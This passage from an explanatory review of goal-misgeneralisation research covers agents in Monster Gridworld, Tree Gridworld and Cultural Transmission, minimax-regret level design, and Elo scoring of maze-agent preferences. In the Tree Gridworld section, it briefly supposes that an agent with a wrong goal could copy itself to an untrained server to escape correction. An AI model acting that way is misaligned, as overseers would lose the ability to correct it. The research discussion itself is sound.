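Monsters are almost always on the grid during the first 25 steps, so an agent that always prefers shields to apples does nearly as well in training as one that prefers them only while monsters remain. Shah and colleagues treat these as the two ends of a range of goals, from the most badly misgeneralised to the intended one. The 25-step agents ended up in between. After the monsters had gone, they collected too many shields and too few apples, but they still collected some apples.

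The training episodes contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart, unlike the mazes where the cheese was always in the corner. The agent ate some apples and received points for them, but never received points for picking up a shield.

Information in the training data is of little use to the agent unless ignoring it reduces its reward. In a made-up example, one training episode in twenty ends with five monster-free steps, during which an agent with a fixed preference for shields misses one apple. The agent loses an average of 0.05 points per episode. If it misses apples at the same rate for the last 175 steps of a test episode, it loses 35 points. Training can therefore do little to change a preference that later loses the agent much more reward. However, the size of the loss does not fully explain this, because a penalty of less than one per cent of the reward was enough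 to change the behaviour of most CoinRun agents.

The lack of points for shields is also weaker evidence than it first appears. Shields earned no points even when collecting them was right, because their value lay in preventing losses. A person who knew the rules would conclude that shields are useless without monsters. But an agent that learns which moves work in which situations, with no model of why, has to experience the monster-free situation to find this out, and the 25-step agents seldom did.

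The extra shields could have been a sensible precaution, since after training on such short episodes the agents had little evidence that destroyed monsters would not come back. However, the inventory holds at most ten shields, so a cautious agent should stop seeking them once it has ten. Checking whether the 25-step agents did so would help to distinguish caution from a preference for shields themselves. In either case, the agents left behind apples that the designers wanted them to collect.

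Shah and colleagues require that the agent be capable of the intended goal, and Monster Gridworld meets this condition more clearly than Keys and Chests does. The 25-step agents went on collecting apples without further tuning, so they evidently had the main skill they needed, whereas the key-collecting agent may have been poor at finding distant chests. It is less clear that the agents did nearly as well as possible at some other task, which Shah and colleagues also require. They describe the misgeneralised goal as collecting apples and shields, but they do not compare the agents with the best possible collector of both. A hard-coded agent of the kind Barnett proposed would have been useful here too.

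Training on 100-step episodes, half the length of the test, was enough to fix the problem because these episodes included time without monsters. More training on 25-step episodes would probably not have helped, because performance on them had already levelled off. A designer who looked only at the training reward would have seen no reason to make the episodes longer.

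## Cutting trees and following a partner: failure while reward is still visible

In the tests described so far, the agents had stopped learning, so missing out on reward could not change their behaviour. An agent that still had access to the reward might correct its mistake. Agents have this access in two experiments by Shah and colleagues. In Tree Gridworld, the reward keeps updating the agent's network for as long as it acts. In Cultural Transmission, the network is fixed during the test, but the agent can see the reward it has just received.

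### Trees that grow from other trees

Tree Gridworld is a 10-by-10 grid that starts with ten trees. The agent sees the whole grid and earns 1 point for each tree it cuts down. Whenever fewer than ten trees are standing, a new one appears on a random empty square with probability

r = max(r_min, r_max · log(1 + n) / log(1 + n_max)),

where n is the number of trees standing, n_max is 10, r_max is 0.3 and r_min is one in a million. Putting numbers into the formula shows how the trees recover:

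| Trees standing | Chance of a new tree per step | Average wait (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.288 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 0.243 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 0.173 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 0.087 | 11.5 |
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 |

In the long run, the agent cannot cut trees faster than they grow, so it earns the most reward by keeping about nine standing. It loses roughly two-thirds of that reward if it lets the number fall to one, and nearly all of it if it cuts the last tree.

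An agent that always heads for the nearest tree will eventually cut the last one. From a random square, it needs between six and seven steps on average to reach a lone tree elsewhere on the grid, and the chance that no second tree appears in that time is about 55 per cent.

### From random steps to deforestation and back

Nobody resets the grid, and learning never stops. For efficiency, Shah and colleagues ran 256 copies of the grid at once, all with the same network. They needed a way to measure how strongly the agent was drawn to trees that did not depend on how many trees it had left itself. At various points in the run, they took the current policy and tested it for 200 steps on a grid with n trees, where every tree regrew as soon as the agent cut it. They then calculated its "affinity" for trees:

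affinity = (ρ_agent − ρ_random) / (ρ_greedy − ρ_random).

Each ρ is the number of trees a policy cuts in the 200 steps. The random policy moves without regard to trees, and the greedy one always goes for them. If the random policy cut 4 trees, the greedy one 24 and the agent 14, the agent's affinity would be 0.5. Shah and colleagues repeated the test 100 times for each number of trees from one to ten. The measure is approximate because the test places the trees at random, whereas the surviving trees in the continuing run tend to be far from the agent.

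At first, the agent moves at random and rarely cuts anything, so most copies of the grid have ten trees. As it learns to cut, its reward rises and the number of trees falls. Soon after the reward peaks, the agent's affinity is clearly above zero even on grids with only one to three trees, and most of the copies lose all their trees. After a long period of almost no reward, the agent's affinity at one to three trees falls to nearly zero, and both the trees and the reward recover. By the end, its affinity is close to zero with up to six trees and rises sharply from seven, and the copies usually have six to nine trees. This describes one randomly chosen run, but runs with other random seeds followed the same pattern.

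An affinity of zero means that the agent cuts trees no more often than random movement would, not that it avoids them. The sharp rise at seven trees shows that the agent can still cut efficiently and cuts less only when trees are scarce.

The agent's improvement created the situation it handled badly. While it was clumsy, the trees grew back faster than it could cut them, so every gain in speed brought more reward. "Cut trees sustainably" and "cut trees as fast as possible" therefore favoured the same changes to the network. The two goals required different behaviour only once the agent was good enough to make trees scarce. The agent in Monster Gridworld did something similar, but its skills were already fixed by then, so a designer could in principle have foreseen the problem by letting the trained agent run for longer. In Tree Gridworld, testing the early agent would not have revealed the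 problem, because the agent could not yet cut quickly enough to do any damage.

### Whether a passing error is a wrong goal

One reader objected that this agent succeeds, because it makes a single mistake, learns from it and ends up cutting trees as its designers wanted. The reader would expect this of a simple learner with no foresight.

Shah and colleagues answer this by counting everything the agent has experienced up to a given moment as training, and whatever it does next as the test. Their companion post, *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, credits the point to Hubinger and concludes that continual learning does not remove the problem. An agent with the wrong goal could even take an action that ends its own correction, such as copying itself to a server where nobody is training it.

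This lets the definition apply to an agent that never stops learning, but it may also make the definition too broad, because every learner sometimes does the wrong thing in a new situation before feedback corrects it. If all such errors counted, the definition would not distinguish goal misgeneralisation from incomplete learning.

The affinity tests help to distinguish confusion from competent pursuit of the wrong goal. An agent confused by a nearly empty grid would wander, and its affinity would be near zero. This agent was drawn to the last few trees, which suggests competence directed at the wrong thing. It is less clear that its goal was to cut trees "as fast as possible", and it would be safer to say that it goes for trees however few are left. Shah and colleagues call its affinity at one to three trees "non-trivial", which is some way short of the 1 that a greedy agent would score.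 They place the agent somewhere on a range with fast cutting at one end.

The slow recovery is weak evidence of how fast the agent could learn, because the agent had very little to learn from. On a bare grid, a tree takes a million steps on average to appear, so even with all 256 copies bare, a new tree would appear in one of them only about every 3,900 steps. The slow recovery therefore does little to show that the agent was incapable of the intended goal, which would rule out goal misgeneralisation under Shah and colleagues' definition. A fair test would copy the agent just before the collapse, put it on fresh grids with three trees each, and compare how quickly it and an untrained network learned to hold back.

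It is therefore reasonable to call the agent just before the collapse a case of goal misgeneralisation, though a weaker one than an agent that keeps running past coins. The term no longer applies once the agent has learned to limit its cutting.

Even a temporary error can do permanent damage. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent cut down every tree and never recovered. The reward function was still in place and correct, but with no trees left, the agent could earn no more reward. Whether an agent can correct itself therefore depends on whether its environment can recover from the mistake, as well as on whether learning continues.

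The deforestation result was hard to check because the team released no code for this experiment. *Reproducing the tree gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralization*, a course project from June 2024, rebuilt the game as a Procgen-style environment from the published description. Its agent was learning to cut trees over about 100,000 training steps, but the author had not yet attempted the longer training needed to look for deforestation.

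### A partner who is always wrong

The Cultural Transmission experiment uses an agent from another DeepMind project. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) trained it to learn a task by watching someone else do it. The agent moves around a bumpy 3D world with obstacles and coloured spheres, and must visit the spheres in a particular cyclic order. The order changes between episodes, and the agent is not told what it is.

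The first sphere the agent enters earns 1 point. Each correct sphere after that earns another point, in either direction around the cycle. An incorrect sphere loses a point, and the agent then continues as if that sphere were its first. Re-entering the sphere it just left earns nothing. Five spheres allow 12 possible cycles, so a random guess is right one time in 12.

During training, the agent usually had a partner, an expert bot that knew the order. The bot disappeared and reappeared at random, which taught the agent to remember what it had seen. Following the bot earned no reward in itself. But the network also had to predict the bot's position, because agents trained without this side task ignored the bot and scored nothing.

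Shah and colleagues tested the trained agent with a partner that stayed throughout the episode. The partner was the usual expert, a bot that acted at random, or an "anti-expert" that always went to an incorrect sphere next. They ran 100 episodes with each, using five spheres, and charted the average scores. The agent did about as well as the expert when paired with it. When paired with the anti-expert, the agent kept following and scored far worse than a random policy would have.

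Under the scoring rules, following could be worse than doing nothing. An agent that follows the expert to 12 spheres in an episode scores 12. If it follows the anti-expert to 12 spheres instead, it gains 1 point for the first and loses 1 for each of the other 11, so it finishes on −10. The better it keeps up with the anti-expert, the more points it loses. An agent that stands still scores 0, and one that happens to enter a single sphere scores 1. Shah and colleagues say that doing nothing or acting at random would usually give one of those two scores.

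The researchers also flipped the agent's view upside down in the same world, and it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This loss of competence is capability misgeneralisation, and it would normally reduce the agent's reward far less than following the anti-expert did. The agent that followed the anti-expert, by contrast, had kept its skills, since it still found its way around obstacles to one sphere after another.

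### A penalty the agent can see

The agent's observations include its past reward, so it could see that it was losing points. With five spheres, a few penalties would have been enough to work out the correct cycle. Suppose the cycle is A, B, C, D, E and the anti-expert leads the agent from A to C, then to E and then to B. The first penalty shows that A and C are not neighbours, which rules out six of the 12 possible cycles. The second rules out four more, and the third leaves only the correct one. An agent that understood the rules could have stopped following after three penalties and earned a point for every sphere from then on.

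Although the agent could see the reward, its weights were fixed, so the reward was just another number in the input, like the distance to a wall. The network would respond to a run of −1s only if it had learned to during training, and it had trained almost entirely with experts that were right. Bhoopchand and colleagues found the failure unsurprising for this reason.

Such networks can learn to use the rewards they see. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent trained in a small, empty world with four spheres and only three possible cycles. It first learned to follow the expert, then to remember the route, and finally to try out orders for itself and settle on the one that was rewarded. Shah and colleagues tested an agent whose training tasks had instead become harder as it improved. In a simpler experiment that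 varied only the size of the world, this kind of adjustment was enough to stop the agent from learning to find the rewarded order for itself. An agent has less reason to learn to do without an expert if it can always benefit from watching one.

### Whether the agent could have done better

A serious objection is that the tested agent could not solve the task without a partner. If it could not work out the order for itself, its trouble with the anti-expert might, by Shah and colleagues' definition, come from a lack of skill rather than a wrong goal.

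This objection accounts for only part of the failure. An inability to find the right order explains why the agent did not score well, but not why it kept collecting penalties when it could have stayed away from the spheres. Avoiding them does not seem hard to learn, since agents trained without any expert learned to keep clear of the spheres altogether and scored 0.

Two episodes in the original project provide better evidence. In both, the bot showed the agent a correct route for 900 steps. In one, the bot then disappeared, and the agent continued along the correct route from memory. In the other, the bot switched to an incorrect route, and the agent followed it, even though it should have been able to repeat the correct route it had just been shown. Bhoopchand and colleagues show only one episode of each kind, but the second is a cleaner demonstration than the anti-expert because a lack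 of skill is a much less plausible explanation.

In another of their episodes, the bot showed an incorrect route for half the episode and then left, and the agent kept repeating that route alone. This behaviour can be explained by "imitate the demonstration", the goal that Shah and colleagues list for this agent, but not by "stay close to the partner", because the partner had left. The agent may have memorised either a path through the world or the order of the spheres, and Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest distinguishing the two by moving the spheres when the expert leaves.

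It is also debatable whether the copying was unintended. The project aimed to produce an agent that copies, and Bhoopchand and colleagues counted it as a success that the agent went round the cycle in the expert's direction in all 1,000 trials. But the agent was rewarded only for visiting the right spheres, never for copying, and the same scoring rules applied in the test. Unlike the choice between a yellow gem and a red line, this failure does not depend on anyone deciding afterwards what the agent should have done. The designers wanted copying that serves the reward. They proposed training with a variety of experts, including noisy ones and ones with different aims, so that the agent would learn whom to copy, but they did not test this.

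### Found and constructed examples

Cultural Transmission is unusual among these experiments because nobody trained the agent in order to make it fail. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) describe the failure as behaviour "that we didn't design". One of the original project's leaders had pointed it out to them.

The test that exposed this failure was more contrived than the training. Nobody came across the agent following a bad partner in ordinary use. Someone had to program a bot to give wrong demonstrations, and Shah and colleagues then made this anti-expert wrong at every step, the one change that put copying in conflict with reward. Milder changes did much less harm. The agent could still learn and remember the route when up to 30 per cent of the expert's movements were noise, and could still succeed by following the expert at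 50 per cent, although it had never met a noisy expert in training. It also learned from human demonstrations and coped with some worlds outside its training range.

Rohin Shah described how much work the other examples took when a reader, Maximilian Kaufmann, asked whether the results had needed much "coaxing". Shah replied from memory and warned that some details were probably wrong. He said the examples found "in the wild" had needed none. For Monster Gridworld, the team knew in advance which failure they wanted and adjusted the game quite a lot before getting clean results. The agent at first ran away from the monsters instead of collecting shields, so the team made the monsters faster. At another stage, the agent moved almost at random and did not plan its routes.

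Tree Gridworld began as a version of the same game for an agent that never stops learning. The team spent a long time looking for an algorithm that worked, but the agent usually failed even to learn to collect shields. They then removed the shields, and the simpler game with trees worked after a little more adjustment.

They also tried many ideas that were left out of the paper. One was that a language model accustomed to summarising news might invent facts when summarising essays that contained none. It sometimes did, but it seemed to Shah to be behaving oddly rather than competently pursuing a wrong goal.

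These searches make it impossible to estimate from the published examples how often goal misgeneralisation occurs, because the paper reports the successes and nobody counted the attempts. But the search involved more than trying set-ups until some agent picked the wrong goal. When Shah describes difficulties with the two gridworlds, the agents had either found another way to play or failed to learn the task. He doesn't mention an agent that spoiled the experiment by learning the intended goal too well. Much of the work seems to have been getting small agents to be competent in an environment where two goals call for different behaviour. If so, failures of this kind could become easier to produce as agents become more capable, though a few recollections about two games are weak evidence for that.

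Shah and colleagues label their CoinRun and Monster Gridworld clips "cherry-picked" and link to randomly selected ones for comparison, while their Cultural Transmission clips are randomly selected. A cherry-picked clip is good evidence that a behaviour exists but poor evidence that it is typical. The Cultural Transmission clips are better evidence of what the agent usually does with an anti-expert, but they all show one trained agent and don't show how often a deployed agent would meet a partner that is reliably wrong.

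DeepMind's public list of examples has the same limitation on a larger scale. The team invited other researchers to submit cases of goal misgeneralisation, but the list leaves out systems whose goals carried over as intended. To estimate frequency, Shah and colleagues suggest taking features that stayed fixed throughout training, changing them in the test, and counting what fraction of the changes leads to a wrong goal. The estimate would still depend on which features the researchers chose. In CoinRun, they could change the colour of the sky a hundred times without finding a failure, yet find one by moving the coin once.

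## Training levels that rarely separate two goals

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of CoinRun's training levels prevented most of the goal failures, but they did not try a smaller share. A designer who varies the training levels widely will probably include, without knowing it, some that separate the intended goal from a proxy, so it matters how rare these levels can be before an agent learns the proxy instead. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, measures this in three maze games. It varies the share of these levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also includes none and all for comparison. The study also tests whether changing how training levels are chosen, while keeping the same reward, changes the goal the agent learns.

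### Regret and the worst level

In a maze game, a level θ fixes the walls, the position of the cheese and the square where the mouse starts. The expected return of a policy π in that level is

V(π; θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ],

the sum of the rewards, each discounted by a factor γ for every step of delay. If Λ is a distribution over levels, V(π; Λ) is the average of V(π; θ) over levels drawn from Λ. Ordinary training tries to raise this average for one fixed training distribution.

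The regret of a policy in a level is the best achievable return there minus the return the policy earns:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

Suppose the cheese is worth 1 point and is 20 steps away, and γ is 0.999. The best return is 0.999¹⁹, or about 0.98. A mouse that takes 40 steps to get there earns about 0.96, so its regret is 0.02. A mouse that goes to the corner and stays there earns nothing and has a regret of 0.98. If walls seal off the cheese, no mouse can earn anything, so every policy has zero regret.

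Minimax expected regret is a different training objective, based on a decision rule that Leonard Savage published in 1951. It looks for the policy whose regret is smallest under whichever distribution of levels makes that regret largest:

min_π max_Λ G(π; Λ).

Because G(π; Λ) is an average over levels, the worst distribution for a policy puts all its weight on that policy's worst levels. The objective therefore amounts to minimising the largest regret in any single level.

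### What an average can hide

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best return for the intended goal. C-distinguishing levels make up a share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels. All other levels are non-distinguishing. Returns range from 0 to 1.

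Theorem 1 concerns training that gets within a small distance ε of the best average return. If α is no larger than ε, at least one policy meets that standard in training but pursues the proxy optimally in deployment, where it falls more than βC short of the best return. The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy in every level. This policy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α.

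For example, suppose 1 per cent of training levels separate the two goals, and a policy that ignores the difference loses 1 unit in each of those levels. Its average loss across all levels is 0.01. If training can end with any policy within 0.02 of the best average, it can end with this one.

Suppose training instead finds a policy whose worst-case regret is within 0.02 of the smallest possible. The policy that ignores the difference has a regret of 1 in every distinguishing level, however rare those levels are. It therefore doesn't qualify, as long as some policy does well in every level. Theorem 2 generalises this by showing that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum comes within ε of the best return in deployment.

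The policy's regret in deployment cannot exceed its worst-case regret, because worst-case regret is the maximum over a set of distributions that includes the deployment distribution. The smallest possible worst-case regret is zero, because a policy that sees the whole level can act optimally in each one. Conversely, any policy that stays within ε of the best return on every possible distribution of levels must satisfy the minimax standard.

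The comparison is a little unfair to average-return training, because a loss of 0.02 in the worst level is a much stricter standard than a loss of 0.02 on average. If training in the example got within 0.001 of the best average, the agent could lose at most 0.1 (0.001/0.01) per distinguishing level. Average-return training can therefore work if it is precise enough, but it needs more precision as distinguishing levels become rarer, and no amount is enough when there are none. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a related formal result, that training in an environment ambiguous between two goals may produce goal misgeneralisation.

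Theorem 1 also shows only that a proxy-seeking policy can score well enough to pass. Whether training will find such a policy depends on inductive bias, which the theorem does not model.

### What the guarantee assumes

Theorem 2 assumes that the policy sees the whole level and that the search for the worst levels is perfect. The guarantee weakens in proportion to the search's shortfall. A bigger problem arises when the policy cannot see the whole level. Suppose the cheese is behind one of two closed doors, and the mouse has time to open only one. Whatever the policy does, its regret will be about 0.5 or more in one of the two versions of this level. Once its worst regret is down to 0.5, improving in other levels does not improve the objective, even if the mouse ignores visible cheese 40 per cent of the time in one of them. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) describe this stagnation in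 *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* and propose a refined objective to prevent it.

Designers don't have to know what the proxy is, but they must be able to train the agent in levels that separate the two goals once the search has found them, and the reward must be correct in those levels. The second requirement is hard to meet because designers are least likely to have checked the reward in unusual situations, and a search for high regret will send the agent into many of them. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) suggests using minimax regret to handle a different uncertainty, how strongly a proxy reward correlates with the true one, but leaves this for future work.

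In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a more general criticism of theories that measure an agent against the best it could have done. Falling short of the best may be harmless, so they also compare the agent with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. The objection is fair if Theorem 1 is read as a result about danger, because a mouse that sits in the corner earns as much as no mouse. It has less force against Theorem 2, because an agent that is always within ε of the best can do worse than no agent only where the best agent would do less than ε better than no agent.

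### Three mazes and two ways of choosing levels

All three games follow experiments by Langosco and colleagues and use a 13-by-13 grid in which each square has a 25 per cent chance of being a wall. Cheese on a Dish adapts their experiment with the gem and the line. The maze contains both cheese and a dish, and the episode ends when the mouse reaches either, but only the cheese earns a reward.

| Game | Proxy | Distinguishing levels | Share at which ordinary training stopped failing |
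|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the top left corner | Cheese placed at random | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys as well as open chests | 10 keys and 3 chests | About 10% |

The ordinary training method, domain randomisation, generates new levels from the fixed training distribution in each round and trains the agent on all of them. The two regret-based methods are forms of unsupervised environment design, in which a separate program chooses the levels. In prioritised level replay, this program keeps a store of 4,096 levels. In some rounds it draws new levels from the training distribution, runs the agent on them without training it, and stores those with the highest estimated regret. In other rounds it trains the agent on levels from the store.

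The second method, ACCEL, also edits stored levels at random and keeps the edited versions with high regret. In the main experiments, an edit could move a wall or the mouse's starting square, for example, but could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

If the mouse always runs to the corner, levels with the cheese there have almost no regret and drop out of the store. A rare level with the cheese elsewhere has a regret of nearly 1 and stays. The agent then trains on such levels much more often than it would under the original distribution, so ignoring the cheese starts to reduce its average return noticeably. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that regret is also a good guide to difficulty, because it is low in levels that are very easy or impossible and highest in levels that are hard but solvable.

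A search for levels with low return can also select levels that no agent could solve. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried such a search in Cheese in the Corner, the cheese was unreachable in about 80 per cent of the stored levels in most runs, compared with about 18 per cent of ordinary training levels. The agents did badly even when the cheese was in the corner, probably because they hardly ever received a reward.

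To estimate regret, the program needs the best achievable return in each level. The researchers tried calculating it exactly, which is possible in a small maze but rarely in a realistic task. They also tried using the highest return the agent had earned in that level.

### How rare is too rare

In Cheese in the Corner, domain randomisation still produced corner-seeking agents when 1 per cent of training levels had randomly placed cheese. These agents trained for 200 million steps, or about 1.6 million levels at 128 steps each, and some 15,600 of those levels had randomly placed cheese. The agents therefore saw many levels that could distinguish reaching the cheese from reaching the corner, but an agent that always went to the corner would lose no more than about 1 per cent of the available return.

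The size of this loss alone does not predict the result. A similarly small loss prevented most of the goal failures in CoinRun, perhaps because a coin usually lies near the agent's route.

As in Keys and Chests, the agents that failed in the two cheese games kept their skills. They did well on non-distinguishing levels, and on distinguishing levels they tended to reach the corner or the dish instead of the cheese.

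Both regret-based methods prevented the failure in Cheese in the Corner when the share of distinguishing levels was 1 per cent, with either way of estimating regret. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three games at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. The reward function, network, learning algorithm and number of steps the agents learned from were the same as for domain randomisation, so the difference in the learned goal must come from which levels the agents trained on. Earlier experiments had shown that adding distinguishing levels by hand could correct an agent's goal, but here a program found and multiplied them without being told which they were.

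Even when average results were good, agents still failed in some mazes. The researchers made 122 versions of one maze, each with the cheese on a different square. Agents trained with the more advanced methods generally found the cheese in more versions, but some still missed it on isolated squares. These results come from one agent per training set-up, while the main results for this game average over eight random seeds.

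The threshold also depends on how prominent the proxy is. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers gave the network the dish's position in six input channels and the cheese's in one, to bias the agent towards the dish and make the failure clearer. With one channel for each, even domain randomisation was somewhat robust when only a small share of levels separated the two goals. Adding dish channels made domain randomisation much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods. A threshold of 1 or 10 per cent was therefore measured on a particular game and network, and a designer could not use it as a safety margin elsewhere.

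Levels that separate the two goals can also be too similar to each other. In another test, the cheese was displaced in only a few levels, and always to somewhere within a square region around the corner. This resembled the region-size experiment in the original maze, but with fewer levels that separated the goals. Domain randomisation did badly on the unrestricted mazes whatever the size of the region, while the regret-based methods succeeded in some cases.

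### Where the search for regret failed

Theorem 2 holds however rare the distinguishing levels are, but in practice every method except ACCEL with exact regret began to fail once their share was small enough. Prioritised level replay can only store levels it has already drawn from the training distribution, so it cannot help if a distinguishing level is never drawn. ACCEL does better because it can make many variants of the few it finds.

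When no training levels distinguished the two goals, ACCEL also failed unless its edits could create such levels. When the researchers let it move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests freely, it filled its store with distinguishing levels that were absent from the training distribution, and it could then prevent the failure. The designer doesn't need to suspect that the agent will learn the wrong goal, but does need a level editor that can move the cheese away from the corner.

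In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation when it estimated regret from the agent's best past return. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent usually opens one chest in a level with ten keys and three chests, and has never opened more there. Its best return equals its usual return, so its estimated regret is zero, although it could have earned nearly two more points. In a level with ten chests, the agent usually opens two but once opened three by luck, so its estimated regret is about 1. ACCEL then keeps the second level and discards the first, which would have corrected the agent.

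Abdel Sadek and colleagues give essentially this explanation. High returns are unlikely by chance where chests are scarce, so the estimate is biased, and ACCEL's greater freedom to edit levels seems to have let the bias affect it more. Using exact regret removed the problem, so the fault lies in the estimate rather than the objective. This is still a serious limitation, because nobody can calculate the best achievable return for most tasks that matter.

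Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) also conclude, in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, that existing regret estimates fail to identify challenging levels. They propose a new estimate, Maximised Negative Advantage, and report that it outperforms the existing ones. They aimed to improve generalisation overall, so a direct test is still needed to show whether it helps against a proxy goal like collecting surplus keys.

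### Why the corner might come first

The closest thing to a replication is a follow-up by Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, although Farrugia-Roberts worked on both studies. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues simplified Cheese in the Corner by removing the inner walls. They placed the cheese at random in 40 to 70 per cent of training levels and in the top left corner in the rest. They trained 14 or 15 agents at each of twelve settings, using a simpler learning algorithm than PPO.

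The agents learned in stages. They first moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Many then spent a long time in a second stage, heading for the top left and collecting the cheese only if it lay on the way. Finally, they switched quite abruptly to going straight to the cheese. At some settings, they skipped the second stage.

Elliott and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between regret and complexity. They measure complexity by the local learning coefficient, λ, which is low when a large region of nearby weight settings performs almost equally well. In 25 agents trained at one setting, the average estimate rose from 28 in the first stage to 126 in the second and 329 in the third. For an idealised Bayesian learner that has seen n episodes, they derive a score for each kind of policy, approximately

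F = nG + λ log n,

where G is the policy's average regret on the training levels and the learner prefers the policy with the lower score. The first term grows faster than the second, so a simple policy with some regret can win early on and lose later. The learner switches to the more complex policy when n / log n reaches Δλ/ΔG, the difference in complexity divided by the difference in regret.

This suggests why it matters that levels separating the two goals are rare. The second stage's corner-seeking policy has extra regret only in levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so ΔG is roughly proportional to the share of those levels. If that share falls tenfold, n / log n must be ten times as large before the learner stops seeking the corner. The theory also gives a reason why training would find the proxy-seeking policy in the first place, which Theorem 1 does not. But it describes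 an idealised learner, and Elliott and colleagues say its exact relation to ordinary gradient-based training is an open question.

If they are right, some agents that appear to have settled on a proxy are only part-way through training. Longer runs of Cheese on a Dish in the 2025 study, with three seeds, partly support this. When one level in 1,000 distinguished the two goals, domain randomisation gradually stopped producing dish-seeking agents as training continued past 200 million steps. The rarer these levels were, the less extra training helped, and even 1,500 million steps did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

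## Predicting goals from training history in 108 maze agents

The experiments so far mostly test whether an agent pursues the goal its designers intended. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Brown and Young try to predict which goal an agent will pursue in a new environment from a description of its training. Many of their agents trained on one goal and then on another, so the study also tests whether the first goal persists after the agent stops training on it.

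### Twelve goals and 276 choices

The agents move around 8-by-8 mazes in which each square has a 20 per cent chance of being a wall. An agent sees the whole maze and gets its reward by reaching an object. The object's position is random, so heading for a fixed place does not work. In training, the object is black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, plus, diamond or ring, giving 12 possible goals.

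Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one goal each for 3 million steps. They trained another 96 agents on one goal for 3 million steps and then, without resetting their weights, on a second goal for 3 million more. They also trained agents in mazes that contained a distractor, a second object that was not the goal, which brought the total to 298.

In the tests, each maze held two objects and the agent could go to either or neither. The researchers added a colour (green) and two shapes (circle and hollow diamond) that no agent had been trained to reach. The resulting four colours and six shapes gave 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with every pair.

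For most of these pairs, the training reward does not define a right choice. An agent trained only on red crosses is offered a red cross in 23 of the 276 pairs. In the other 253, as in the 2022 choice between a yellow gem and a red line, its behaviour alone shows only which object it prefers.

### One score for each object

Brown and Young summarise each agent's choices with Elo scores, the system that rates chess players. Every object gets a score V, and the probability that the agent reaches object A rather than object B depends only on the difference between their scores:

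P(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

Suppose an agent's score is 200 for a red cross and −100 for a blue ring. The difference is 300, so P(A), the cross's share of the episodes in which the agent reaches one of the two, is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.75)), or about 0.85. Reaching neither has a score of 0, so the scores also predict how often that happens. In 100 episodes, the agent should reach the cross about 67 times, the ring 12 times and neither 21 times. Because the ring's score is negative, the agent would ignore the ring more often than not if it were the only object available. The real agents did not pursue most objects, so their scores were negative on average.

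An agent's 276 choices might not fit any set of 24 scores. For example, no scores could reproduce a preference for A over B, B over C and C over A. To test for coherence, Brown and Young calculated each agent's scores from three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the remaining quarter. They repeated this until they had held out every pair once. The scores predicted the agent's preferred object in 89.73 per cent of cases, excluding pairs in which the two objects' shares differed by less than 10 percentage points.

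This is good evidence that an agent's preferences carry over from one choice to another, so an observer can rank what it pursues. The scores also describe mixed goals well. An agent that usually goes for crosses but sometimes for red objects gets graded scores, but a test for one fixed goal might miss the pattern.

Coherence is much weaker evidence that the agent has a goal in any richer sense. A network that turned towards whatever most activated one of its filters would also have a consistent ranking, as does a magnet that pulls harder on iron than on nickel. Unlike the agents-and-devices test, the study does not compare its scores with a description that leaves goals out.

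The scores also average over distance, which strongly affected the choices of the cheese-seeking mouse that Mini and colleagues studied. Brown and Young trained their agents with a discount factor of 0.95, so a reward ten steps further away was worth about 60 per cent as much. An 85 per cent preference for crosses could therefore mean that the agent chooses the cross unless the ring is much closer, or that it sometimes chooses the ring for no apparent reason.

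Some contacts are also accidental. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, by Ramanauskas and Şimşek, measured how often this happens in smaller mazes by pairing a yellow line with an invisible object. The agent stepped on the invisible object about 20 per cent of the time on its way to the line, so the researchers treated an 80 per cent share as a full preference. Accidents should be rarer in Brown and Young's larger mazes, but they may still make the agents' preferences look somewhat weaker than they are.

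### What the first goal leaves behind

To compare colours with shapes, Brown and Young averaged an agent's scores over all the objects that shared a feature. The agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses of any colour to red objects of any shape. The agent trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Across the 12 one-stage agents, shape tended to outweigh colour. The cross had the strongest influence, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest.

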